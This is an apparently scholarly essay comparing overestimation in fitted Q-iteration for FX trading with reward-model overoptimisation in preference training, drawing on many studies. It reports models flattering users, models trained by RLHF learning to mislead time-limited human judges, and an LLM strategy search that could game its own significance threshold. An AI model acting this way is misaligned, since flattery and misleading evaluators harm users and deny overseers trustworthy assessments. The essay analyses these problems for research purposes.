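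In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had language models propose, test and revise stock-trading strategies, about a hundred per search. All 16 searches without any correction reported a strategy. In another 37, a strategy had to beat the score expected from luck alone after that many attempts, and 36 of these searches reported nothing. For every group of searches, the confidence interval for performance on new data included zero. The hundred or so strategies in a search behaved like six to eight independent ones.

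Riva and colleagues guarded against this kind of selection by choosing models on 2019 data and testing them on 2020 data, much as the double estimator splits its data. But their preference for five-minute holding comes from the 2020 results, so it needs another test. A later paper, *Addressing Non-Stationarity in FX Trading with Online Model Selection* (Riva, Bisi and colleagues, 2022), casts some doubt on that preference. It used a different regression method and chose models on 2020 data, and ten-minute holding beat five-minute holding for the pound at all eight settings tried.

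### Only the answers somebody compared

Preference data have no counterpart to the nine computed records. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a set of people's judgements on answers from many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that this was as of its last update and that it is always good to check the latest sources. The labeller preferred the second answer.

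A trader with three possible positions can calculate the reward for each from one price change, whereas a comparison of two answers shows only which of those two is preferred. No formula gives the label for a third answer, such as Ramaphosa's name alone, or for any other answer the model might have given. A developer can ask someone to judge such an answer or rely on the reward model's extrapolation.

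The label also doesn't record why the answer was preferred. The preferred answer is correct, longer and more cautious, and any of these could explain the choice. A reward model trained on many such pairs might learn to reward correct names, long answers or advice to check elsewhere. To separate these possibilities, a developer needs pairs that differ in only one of these respects.

Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model that makes this precise. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numbers describing a prompt and an answer, and let the score be the weighted sum $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. The probability of a preference is then

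$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\eta^\top\big[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

If a feature never differs between the two answers in a pair, it drops out of the formula and the data don't determine its weight. For example, if no answer in the data contains invented references, the comparisons give no information about how bad invented references are, and the policy may start to produce them. If correct answers in the data are always longer by the same amount, the comparisons determine the combined effect of correctness and length, but not how to divide it between them. Unlike ordinary noise, this ambiguity would remain however many more pairs of the same kind were collected.

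### What a comparison can fix

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if we add a number $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to a prompt $x$, even if the number differs from prompt to prompt. (The term $Z(x)$ drops out of DPO's loss for the same reason.) Comparisons therefore determine only score differences between answers to the same prompt. If an answer to a medical question scores 3 and an answer to a request for a poem scores 1, it doesn't follow that the medical answer is better.

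This doesn't affect the choice of an answer, because best-of-n sampling compares answers to one prompt, and the extra term cancels in the exact solution of preference training. But FQI couldn't work with such scores, because its targets contain the value of the next state, $\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$, and adding $c(s')$ to the values there would change the target by $\gamma c(s')$. A trader deciding whether to hold a position needs to know whether the state it leads to is worth more than the alternatives, not just which action is best in that state. Profits have a natural zero, since a trader who stays flat earns nothing, but comparisons between answers don't provide one.

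The missing zero also affects what overestimation means for a reward model. The gap between a score and a true reward is arbitrary unless both have the same starting point. One can fix this by measuring the chosen answer $\hat y$ against the average answer of the reference policy:

$$\text{overestimate} = \big[\hat r(x,\hat y) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\,\hat r\,\big] - \big[r(x,\hat y) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\,r\,\big]$$

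Gao and colleagues similarly shifted their proxy and gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. This convention gives the optimiser's curse a clear meaning in preference training too, so I don't think the lack of a fixed zero is a serious objection to the comparison with FQI.

The unit of measurement is more troublesome, because it depends on how consistently people choose. If one answer is better than another by 2 on some scale of real quality, careful labellers might prefer it 88% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a score difference of 2. Hurried labellers might prefer it only 73% of the time, which becomes a difference of 1. Trading profits don't have this problem, because a dollar is the same unit however careless the trader was.

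Disagreement between people causes a similar ambiguity. If 60% of labellers strongly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, the score difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. It would be the same if every labeller found the answers nearly equal and chose the first 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from person to person. A reward model with one score per answer treats the differences between people as noise. In the first case, a policy that always gives the majority's favourite answer serves 40% of its users badly, and this cannot be detected from the scores.

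### When people prefer the wrong answer

With unlimited comparisons, suitable coverage and a flexible enough reward model, the score of an answer approaches whatever drives the labellers' choices. We can write this as $u + b$, where $u$ is what people want from an answer and $b$ is the label error. More data reduces the estimation error but not $b$.

Selecting on $b$ follows the same mathematics as selecting on noise. Suppose $u$ and $b$ are independent and normal across the reference policy's answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The best of 16 answers then has an average score of 1.97 but an average $u$ of only 1.58, even though the reward model predicts the labels perfectly. Someone who saw only these two figures could mistake the gap for ordinary maximisation bias. Scoring the answers with a second reward model, trained on fresh labels from the same people, would show which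 it was, because the two models would share $b$ but not their estimation errors.

Length is the most familiar source of label error. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained language models with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. This reproduced most of the measured improvement from ordinary preference training. The result shows that the training and its evaluation reward length heavily, but it doesn't show how much of that reward is mistaken, because longer answers often contain more of what people asked for.

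The evidence on flattery is clearer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Yet they rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. Since these ratings came directly from people, a poorly fitted reward model can't explain them.

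OpenAI met the same problem in a product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Small-scale user tests had looked good before the release. The ratings came from ordinary use of the product, so the labels did not come from unfamiliar kinds of conversation. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

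People can also approve of an answer because it persuades them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether answers were correct. Preference training made the models better at convincing these judges, but not better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems. This suggests label error can grow during training, as the policy learns which mistakes people miss. However, judges with an hour to test each program would presumably accept fewer bad ones.

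A small label error can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, that flattery adds 0.5 to an answer's score without making it any better, and that the answers are otherwise alike. Labellers would then choose a flattering answer over a plain one only 62% of the time, a mild bias that more labels would measure more precisely but not remove. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 148, as it does for any answer overrated by 0.5, so the trained policy flatters the user 97% of the time.

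### A policy that writes its own candidates

In the currency studies, the policy chooses one of three positions, or one of five when it can trade two currencies. Its choice affects only its own position and the fees it pays. It doesn't affect prices, and choosing an overrated trade doesn't make that trade more common in the market.

A language model produces the answers that the reward model scores, and training makes the overrated ones more frequent. If the policy changes enough, it gives answers that the reference policy would almost never have given. The number of candidates also affects the bias. With three positions and one shared price change, the bias from noise is at most 0.80 standard errors per decision, whereas the best of 1,000 independently scored answers is 3.24 standard deviations above the average. Neither figure accounts for a policy that learns where the errors are.

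Preference data also differ from trading records because an answer influences the person who judges it, whereas a small trade doesn't change the exchange rate that determines its profit. The answer is often the main evidence that person has about whether it is right, so a wrong answer with a confident explanation can earn a better label than the same answer without one.

The search for trading strategies is a closer match for this than FQI's choice of position. In Gençay's experiments, a language model writes candidate strategies, receives their scores and writes more. To correct for luck, he requires the best strategy to beat a threshold, which is the spread of the scores so far multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of attempts. He shows that a search could exploit this by adding strategies with average scores, because each one reduces the measured spread by more than it raises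 the factor, which lowers the threshold. By his formula, adding fifty such strategies to the first hundred lowers it by about 14%. His main remedy is to let the threshold rise but never fall, although this still gives the search a mild incentive to add harmless filler instead of exploring.

The trading data record money rather than opinions, yet the search can still manipulate the test. An optimiser that generates its own candidates can therefore cause this problem even when the labels contain no errors. In preference training, the test also includes a person whom the candidates can persuade.

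### Past profit as a faulty target

A defender of the comparison with FQI can reply that profit is also an imperfect label. A trading log records what an action earned in the past, while the trader wants to know what it will earn next. If the market has changed, the difference between the two behaves like label error. More records from the old market make the estimate of past earnings more precise but do not remove this error.

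In the 2022 paper, Riva and colleagues make this criticism of their own field, arguing that choosing a model by its recent profits is "inherently flawed" because it assumes that the past year's patterns will continue. Their best model for the Australian dollar made 19.95% in 2020, the year used to choose it, and no profit at all in 2021. The earlier study by Bisi and colleagues shows similar swings, although the method was the same each time. On an investment of $100,000, their euro models earned an average of $11,218 in 2017, $646 in 2018 and $5,219 in 2019.

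Selection is another possible reason for the Australian result, besides a changed market. Riva and colleagues compared 160 combinations of settings, iterations and holding times for that currency. The 2021 study's figures imply that the yearly return of such a strategy varies by about 10 percentage points through luck. If the 160 models were equivalent to seven independent ones, as Gençay's hundred roughly were, the best would make about 13.5% on average without any skill. Selection could therefore account for much of the 19.95%, and one bad year isn't enough to distinguish selection from a change in the market.

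Even a correct record of profit may not capture what a trader cares about, because most traders also want to avoid risk, and they differ in how much return they would give up to avoid it. *The QLBS Q-Learner Goes NuQLear* (Halperin, 2018) applies FQI to hedging, where a trader holds shares to offset the risk of having sold an option. The reward includes a penalty for variance that depends on the trader's attitude to risk. The paper also considers data in which an analyst sees the prices and the trader's actions but has to infer the rewards from the actions. This is close to preference training, where developers infer a reward from people's choices.

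These replies weaken the contrast between money and opinion, but an important difference remains in how errors come to light. When a market changes, the effect shows up in the next day's profits. Riva and colleagues use this in their 2022 method, which divides the money among six FQI models and shifts it each morning towards those that have recently done well. The method can track all six because the profit of a small trade can be calculated even if nobody made it. For the Australian dollar, it ended 2021 with a gain. But someone who rates a chatbot's answers the next day may like the same flattery as before, so new ratings can confirm the error. Finding the error takes other evidence, such as running the program the model wrote or asking how people behave after taking its advice, as Cheng and colleagues did.

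## Whether errors build up over steps and training rounds

In FQI, errors grow because each round of fitting takes its targets from the largest estimates of the previous round. For the ten equally good currencies, a selection error of 0.31 percentage points became an overestimate of about 30. By contrast, someone who likes the same flattery every day repeats an error without making it larger. How much of the FQI account applies to language models depends on whether errors grow in a similar way during preference training.

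### What one step leaves out

FQI's accumulation formula gives zero inflation at the end of the first round, and reward-model training stops there. The multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which was 99 in the currency example, therefore does not apply. Bellman completeness is not needed either, because the reward model never has to fit targets made from its own estimates.

Running plain FQI token by token would make errors build up over steps again. Without discounting, every token except the last adds a selection error $c$, so the value at the start of a $T$-token answer is too high by $(T-1)c$. With 500 tokens and $c = 0.01$, the excess is about 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 5 means winning 99% of comparisons.

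Overoptimisation can occur without errors building up over steps or training rounds, since it also occurs with best-of-n sampling, which involves no value estimates and no training of the policy.

The gap between proxy and gold reward widens because the policy gives overrated answers more often. The reward model's error on a given answer stays the same, so the widening isn't a sign that errors are building up.

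### Value networks without a maximum

PPO does estimate values token by token. Alongside the language model, it trains a value network that takes a partial answer and predicts the total reward still to come. *Q-SFT* (2024), which describes a Q-learning method for language models, defines the value of a policy and the optimal value as

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

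PPO's network estimates the mean value of the next tokens under the policy, while FQI's targets use the highest estimated value. Suppose the ten currencies were instead ten equally good next tokens, with the same noise in their estimates, and the policy was equally likely to choose any of them. The highest estimate would again be 0.31 too high on average, but the mean of all ten would have no bias.

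PPO still bootstraps. It judges each token by its advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value network had predicted. The usual estimate, without discounting, is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the rewards and the first prediction. Gao and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$. For a token with 99 more to follow, the reward model's final score then has a direct weight of $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.6%, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the network's later predictions. Errors in those predictions therefore affect earlier tokens, but the formula contains no maximum that would push them upwards.

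PPO can also check the value network's predictions, because the network's target is the reward model's score, which PPO computes for every finished answer. New answers therefore correct a prediction that was too high. The robot agent that could act in the simulation corrected its estimates in the same way. This argument isn't conclusive, since the policy shifts towards tokens that looked good partly because of errors in the value network, which is a mild form of selection. But an inflated value network should mainly make training slower or less stable. It can't raise the score of a finished answer or change how far that score departs from what people want.

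Some methods have no value network at all. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, draws a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO has no learned value estimates to bootstrap from, but it can still favour answers because of noise in their scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores can make this worse. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only through small errors in the reward model, the division scales those errors up to the size of a real difference in quality.

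### Direct preference optimisation as Q-learning

DPO trains on whole answers and looks like the furthest thing from FQI. But Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that it can be read as learning an action value for every token. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

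where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$. The second formula is a soft maximum, close to the one in the KL-penalised version of FQI. Adding up the first equation over an answer, every intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the value of the prompt is left, and it cancels as $Z(x)$ did, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

The soft maximum appears in DPO's Bellman equation, but training never uses it to compute a target. FQI computes next-state values from its previous fit and regresses on targets that include them. DPO fits the preference labels, and the Bellman equation holds automatically because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. An error in one token's value therefore can't become part of the target for another. DPO may still learn the wrong reward from the labels, but that is a one-step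 error.

One piece of evidence that the token values are meaningful comes from a summary of a post about a job interview, edited to change the salary offer to 250k and the job to a management position. The DPO model's token-level rewards changed at the two false statements and hardly anywhere else. This single example shows that DPO can attribute errors to individual tokens, but not how reliably it does so.

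Searching over these values reintroduces maximisation. Beam search extends several partial answers and keeps the most probable ones after every token. On 256 Reddit posts, keeping five partial answers raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, answers became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as overoptimisation.

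A few methods apply true Q-learning to language models, and the FQI account should hold in full for them. *VerifierQ* (2024) trains a model to judge reasoning and treats a whole utterance as one action. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and utterances of $n$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible actions, and a fixed data set contains hardly any of them. *VerifierQ* describes overestimation as particularly severe here and penalises high values to counter it.

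### Search guided by step scores

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. In step-level beam search, a language model writes several candidates for each step, the process reward model scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search extends only the few with the highest scores.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how this affects the chance of success. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and assume that scores contain a bounded bias and normally distributed noise. Suppose a search keeps only the top-scoring one of eight candidates. Two are viable, and on average they score two standard deviations of the noise higher than the other six. A non-viable candidate still gets the top score about 11%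 of the time. If every step is like this, only about 10% of searches are still on a viable path after 20 steps. Keeping more candidates helps, because the search then fails only if all the candidates it keeps are non-viable.

This is a build-up over steps, but of a different kind from FQI's. The process reward model scores each longer solution afresh, so an overestimate at step 3 isn't added to the score at step 4. Instead, each step raises the chance that the search has discarded every good path. The calculation probably overstates the danger for current models. The 20 steps aren't independent risks if a flaw in an early line keeps misleading the scorer. Also, a model that can write "that was a mistake" can recover from many beginnings that look hopeless.

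In experiments, this kind of search does scale badly. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared it with sampling many solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any final solution was right. On school mathematics, search guided by a process reward model solved over 20 percentage points more problems than sampling when each produced one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind. On competition mathematics it was nearly 30 points behind. The measure favours sampling, which never has to choose between candidates, but Yu and colleagues also found that search often discarded correct work. In searches guided by a related kind of scorer, 77% to 89% of failures involved discarding every valid path at some step.

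Part of the problem appears at the first step. Generating more candidates for that step, up to 256, produced valid paths for more problems, but the scorers' choices barely improved and sometimes got worse. This is ordinary one-step overoptimisation, and it happens again at each further step.

Researchers disagree about how the errors change as a solution gets longer. Joo and Klabjan assume that scores become more accurate towards the end, when the outcome is clearer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that scores become less accurate towards the end for a 7-billion-parameter model and its matching process reward model. It also finds that tree search uses more compute than best-of-n without performing better.

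Noise can't explain all of these failures. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems in which beam search fails even with exact step values for the KL-penalised objective, unless the number of paths it keeps grows exponentially with answer length. These values average over the continuations the reference policy might write, so a beginning with many fairly good continuations can outrank the beginning of the best answer.

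### A prediction for repeated labelling

Each round of FQI makes its own new targets, whereas each round of preference training gets new labels from people on the current policy's answers. We would therefore expect further rounds of preference training to correct errors.

Gao and colleagues worked out how much this should help. In one round of reinforcement learning, the gold reward at distance $d$ from the starting policy is $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, with $d$ the square root of the KL divergence. Now split the same distance into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, each with a fresh reward model, and add up the gains:

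$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac dk\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

Using $k$ rounds gains $\beta d\log k$ but leaves the term $\alpha d$ unchanged. Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to selection on noise, so fresh labels would not reduce the part of the problem that comes from such selection.

The derivation assumes that distances add up and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round. The first assumption is reasonable for PPO, because without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The second is more doubtful, since a reward model trained on several rounds of labels should be better than one trained on a single round.

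The formula also implies gains that look too large. Four rounds would give 2.4 times the gold reward of a single round at the distance where the single round peaks. If each of the four rounds reached its own peak, both the distance and the gold reward would be four times as large, and a hundred rounds would multiply both by a hundred. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when rounds become very short, and they left experiments with several rounds to others.

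### What happens over several rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in which a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters judged the comparisons in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

The best procedure pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round instead of compounding. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, although some overoptimisation remained. The improvements became small after three rounds.

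The $\log k$ formula also predicts slowing gains. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. But these experiments can't confirm the formula. Restarting the policy prevents distances from accumulating across rounds, and pooling the labels gives later reward models more data, which would help even if the new answers were no more informative than the old ones.

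When Wolf and colleagues instead started each round from the last round's policy, as the formula assumes, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged training had left its answers with too little variety to improve. This damage passed from round to round through the policy, although the reward model was new each time. Each round was also a full-length training run, whereas the formula describes many short runs that stop before doing harm.

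*Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies biases that preference training amplifies because they occur more often in preferred answers, and gives an example of one that lasted through several rounds of fresh labels. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and the researchers retrained the original policy on all the labels so far. In each of the first three rounds, the share of biased answers rose rapidly towards 100%. It rose more slowly in the fourth, and in the fifth the new reward model largely suppressed the bias, though answer quality fell somewhat. Although the bias persisted for several rounds, it didn't get stronger from one round to the next.

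The best case for compounding comes from Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They point out that the policy chooses the data on which the next reward model trains, so it also influences that model's future errors. They write the reward that a far-sighted policy would maximise as

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

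where $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters from training on the answer $y$, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which a change raises the policy's average score. The second term is negative for overrated answers whose correction would lower the policy's scores. Ordinary training ignores it and exploits the overrated answers now. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on such answers can then reinforce the errors.

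In a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a known true reward, ordinary training first approached the best action and then drifted away, while training with the extra term reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger reward models often did much better without any correction. The simulated reward model trained on only the latest 50 examples, so it could forget what it had learned elsewhere, whereas Wolf and colleagues' best procedure kept all the examples.

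Their test with a 1-billion-parameter language model gives weaker support. After 500 rounds of selecting the best of eight answers, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 63% of decided comparisons. However, this corrected policy used the true preferences while selecting answers, which is an advantage in itself. A version that didn't use them won 55%. Neither figure measures whether the reward model's error grew over the rounds.

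Errors could also compound through the labellers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests that users may favour traits such as flattery or warmth, and that their tastes may drift towards whatever models already do. Each update on new ratings could then strengthen the trait further. Collecting fresh labels would not prevent this, because they would reflect the changed tastes.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

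The October 2026 study by Hu and Tang measures directly how selection errors behave over many rounds, though in loops that rewrite instructions and not in preference training. If a round produces $K$ rewrites whose true effects have standard deviation $s$, and each measured effect has its own noise with standard deviation $e$, the best-scoring rewrite's gain is too high on average by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

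where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, or 1.03 for four rewrites. With $s = 3$ percentage points and $e = 6$, the overstatement is 5.5 points. Four times as many questions would halve $e$ and reduce it to 2.2. Noise that all the rewrites share, such as a lucky score for the current version, doesn't affect which one wins and averages zero on new questions.

The formula describes the winner before the loop decides whether to accept it. Accepting only apparent improvements makes the bias worse when most rewrites are harmful, as they were here. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. Suppose a single rewrite lowers accuracy by $e$. It looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect is too high by $1.53e$ on average. The loop then records an average gain of about half of $e$, although accuracy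 has fallen by $e$.

Over further rounds, inflation accumulates differently in FQI and these loops. FQI adds the old inflation to the new target, whereas a loop that reuses its questions subtracts it, because the measured gain is the new version's score minus the current version's. A current version that scored well by luck is therefore harder to beat. With 16 questions, acceptances overstated the gain by 9.1 points in the first round, but by only 5.2 points when the loop had already selected the current version, although the noise model for fresh questions gives 9.7. Total inflation after 11 to 20 rounds was 13.6 points, which is more than after the first round but far less than if every round had added another 9. With 256 questions, the total was 1.7 points. Hu and Tang call the possible mechanism lock-in, and say that their data are consistent with it but do not isolate it as the cause.

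Drawing new questions every round would remove this limit on the build-up of errors. Hu and Tang prove that if all rewrites are equally harmful, such a loop gets steadily worse even though each rewrite it accepts appears to be an improvement.

They also tested stricter rules for accepting the best-scoring rewrite, in a study whose hypotheses they fixed in advance.

| Rule | Accepts the rewrite if | Final accuracy on separate questions, compared with greedy |
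| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | it scores above the current version | |
| Select-then-confirm | it wins on one half of the questions and again on the other | 1.6 points lower |
| Bayesian gate | its expected true gain, using a pilot run as the prior, is positive | 2.1 points lower |
| McNemar's test | it is significantly better at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on a question-sorting task, for two model sizes |

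The first two differences could be chance, but none of the rules helped over whole runs. A Bayesian rule can require a very large measured gain. If rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with $s = 3$ and $e = 6$ as before and independent noise, it accepts only measured gains above $5 \times 36/9 = 20$ points. Using more questions worked better on the sorting task, where going from 16 to 256 raised the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school mathematics, using more questions made no clear difference.

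### How compounding would show itself

In preference training, compounding over rounds would mean that the reward model's error in one round makes its error in the next round larger. A researcher could test this by training the first reward model to give a small bonus, say 0.2, to answers that contain some harmless phrase, then running several rounds with honest labels and no bonus. After each round, they would measure how much the current reward model overrates the phrase on the same fixed pairs of answers. Honest labels should shrink the 0.2 towards zero. The error would be compounding if it grew instead, while a second run without the planted bonus showed no such growth. Each round should use the same number of labels, because extra data could reduce the error and mask the effect.

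If errors built up over steps as they do in FQI, PPO's value network would overestimate the reward model's score most at the start of an answer and less towards the end, where each prediction builds on fewer later estimates. One could test this by stopping an answer at different tokens, letting the policy finish it many times from each, and comparing the average score from the reward model with the value network's prediction.

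## Whether the remedies for one problem work on the other

Researchers have tried many remedies for overoptimisation, and their results are evidence about its cause. If independent noise makes scores too high, averaging several reward models should help, and a reward model that played no part in choosing an answer should score it without this upward bias. If the cause is poor coverage, pessimism should help, because it lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. None of these should do much against label error, because reward models trained on the same kind of labels learn the same mistakes, often on familiar answers.

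If an ensemble (several reward models whose scores a developer combines) reduces overoptimisation, that doesn't prove noise was the cause, because averaging the scores also helps when the reward models extrapolate in different directions.

### How much a second reward model can reveal

Two reward models usually share some of their errors. Write their scores for an answer as

$$S_1 = R + B + E_1, \qquad S_2 = R + B + E_2$$

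where $R$ is the true reward, $B$ is the error that all the reward models share, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are errors of their own. Let all four be independent and normal, with a variance of 1 for $R$ and 0.5 for each of the others. Someone who picks an answer with the first model and gets a score of $s$ should then expect

$$\mathbb{E}[S_2 \mid S_1 = s] = \frac{1 + 0.5}{2}\,s = 0.75\,s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid S_1 = s] = \frac{1}{2}\,s$$

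The best of 16 answers scores 2.50 on average under the model that chose it and 1.87 under the second model, but its true average score is 1.25. A developer who compares the two models sees a gap of 0.62, which is half the actual overestimate. In general, the share of the overestimate that this comparison reveals is the variance of $E$ divided by the combined variance of $B$ and $E$.

More labels can make this check misleading. Suppose four times as many labels cut the variance of $E$ to 0.125 but leave $B$ unchanged. The three averages become 2.25, 2.08 and 1.39. The visible gap shrinks by almost three quarters, to 0.17, but the real gap shrinks only from 1.25 to 0.87.

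Averaging reward models has the same limit. With the original variances, the best of 16 answers has these true rewards:

| Score used to choose | Average true reward |
| --- | --- |
| One reward model | 1.25 |
| Lowest score from five models | about 1.35 |
| Average of five models | 1.40 |
| Average of unlimited models | 1.44 |
| The true reward itself | 1.77 |

Even an ensemble of unlimited size recovers only 37% of what is lost to the errors. Taking the lowest of five noisy scores does worse than averaging them, because the minimum varies more than the mean.

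Besides label error, reward models can share an error because they all extrapolate the same way or because they all learned from the same unlucky sample of labels. The second reason applies to most published ensembles, since their members train on identical data. For example, if an analyst fitted ten regressions to one trading log with different random seeds, averaging them would cancel out the effects of the seeds, but the luckiest currency in the log would still look best in all ten.

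### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 gold-model experiment with five proxies instead of one. The proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and the gold reward. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

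The ensemble's five scores were combined in three ways: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). With proxies of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold reward of best-of-n by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

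In PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty, of strength 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as strong, which limited the gold reward. The five models also disagreed more as training went on. With clean labels, the variance among their rewards nearly tripled when PPO optimised the mean, and rose much less under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold under the mean and by 20% under the variance penalty.

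Noise of equal size on every answer can't easily explain this growth in disagreement. Such noise would make the variance penalty roughly the same for every answer, so it wouldn't change which answer scores highest. The penalty can improve on the mean only if the models disagree more about some answers than others, as they should where data are scarce. The results therefore give some support to the coverage view. They provide little evidence about label error, because random reversals don't favour any kind of answer.

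Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

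The same models disagreed much more about selected answers. For best-of-n on those summaries, the chosen answer's average scores were:

| Samples $n$ | Model that chose it | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At 16 samples, selection raised the score by 1.78 under the model used to select, and by 1.35, or 76% as much, under models with different pretraining. This share was 75% in the worked example. The measured share stays near 76% from two samples to 64, as the Gaussian model predicts. But the 76% includes both real quality and any errors that all 25 models share, and the two can't be separated using these scores because the table has no measure of true quality.

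Models with the same pretraining showed 89% of the gain, so about half of the visible disagreement came from pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model several times would miss that half. The models' rankings also drifted apart during reinforcement learning, most under a weak KL penalty, which again suggests a coverage problem.

Ensembles with varied pretraining helped the most. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when selected by a single model's score, 87.3% when selected by the mean score of five separately fine-tuned models, and 90.0% when selected by the mean score of five separately pretrained models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences determined which summary won. In reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters, the policy overoptimised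 even the ensembles with varied pretraining.

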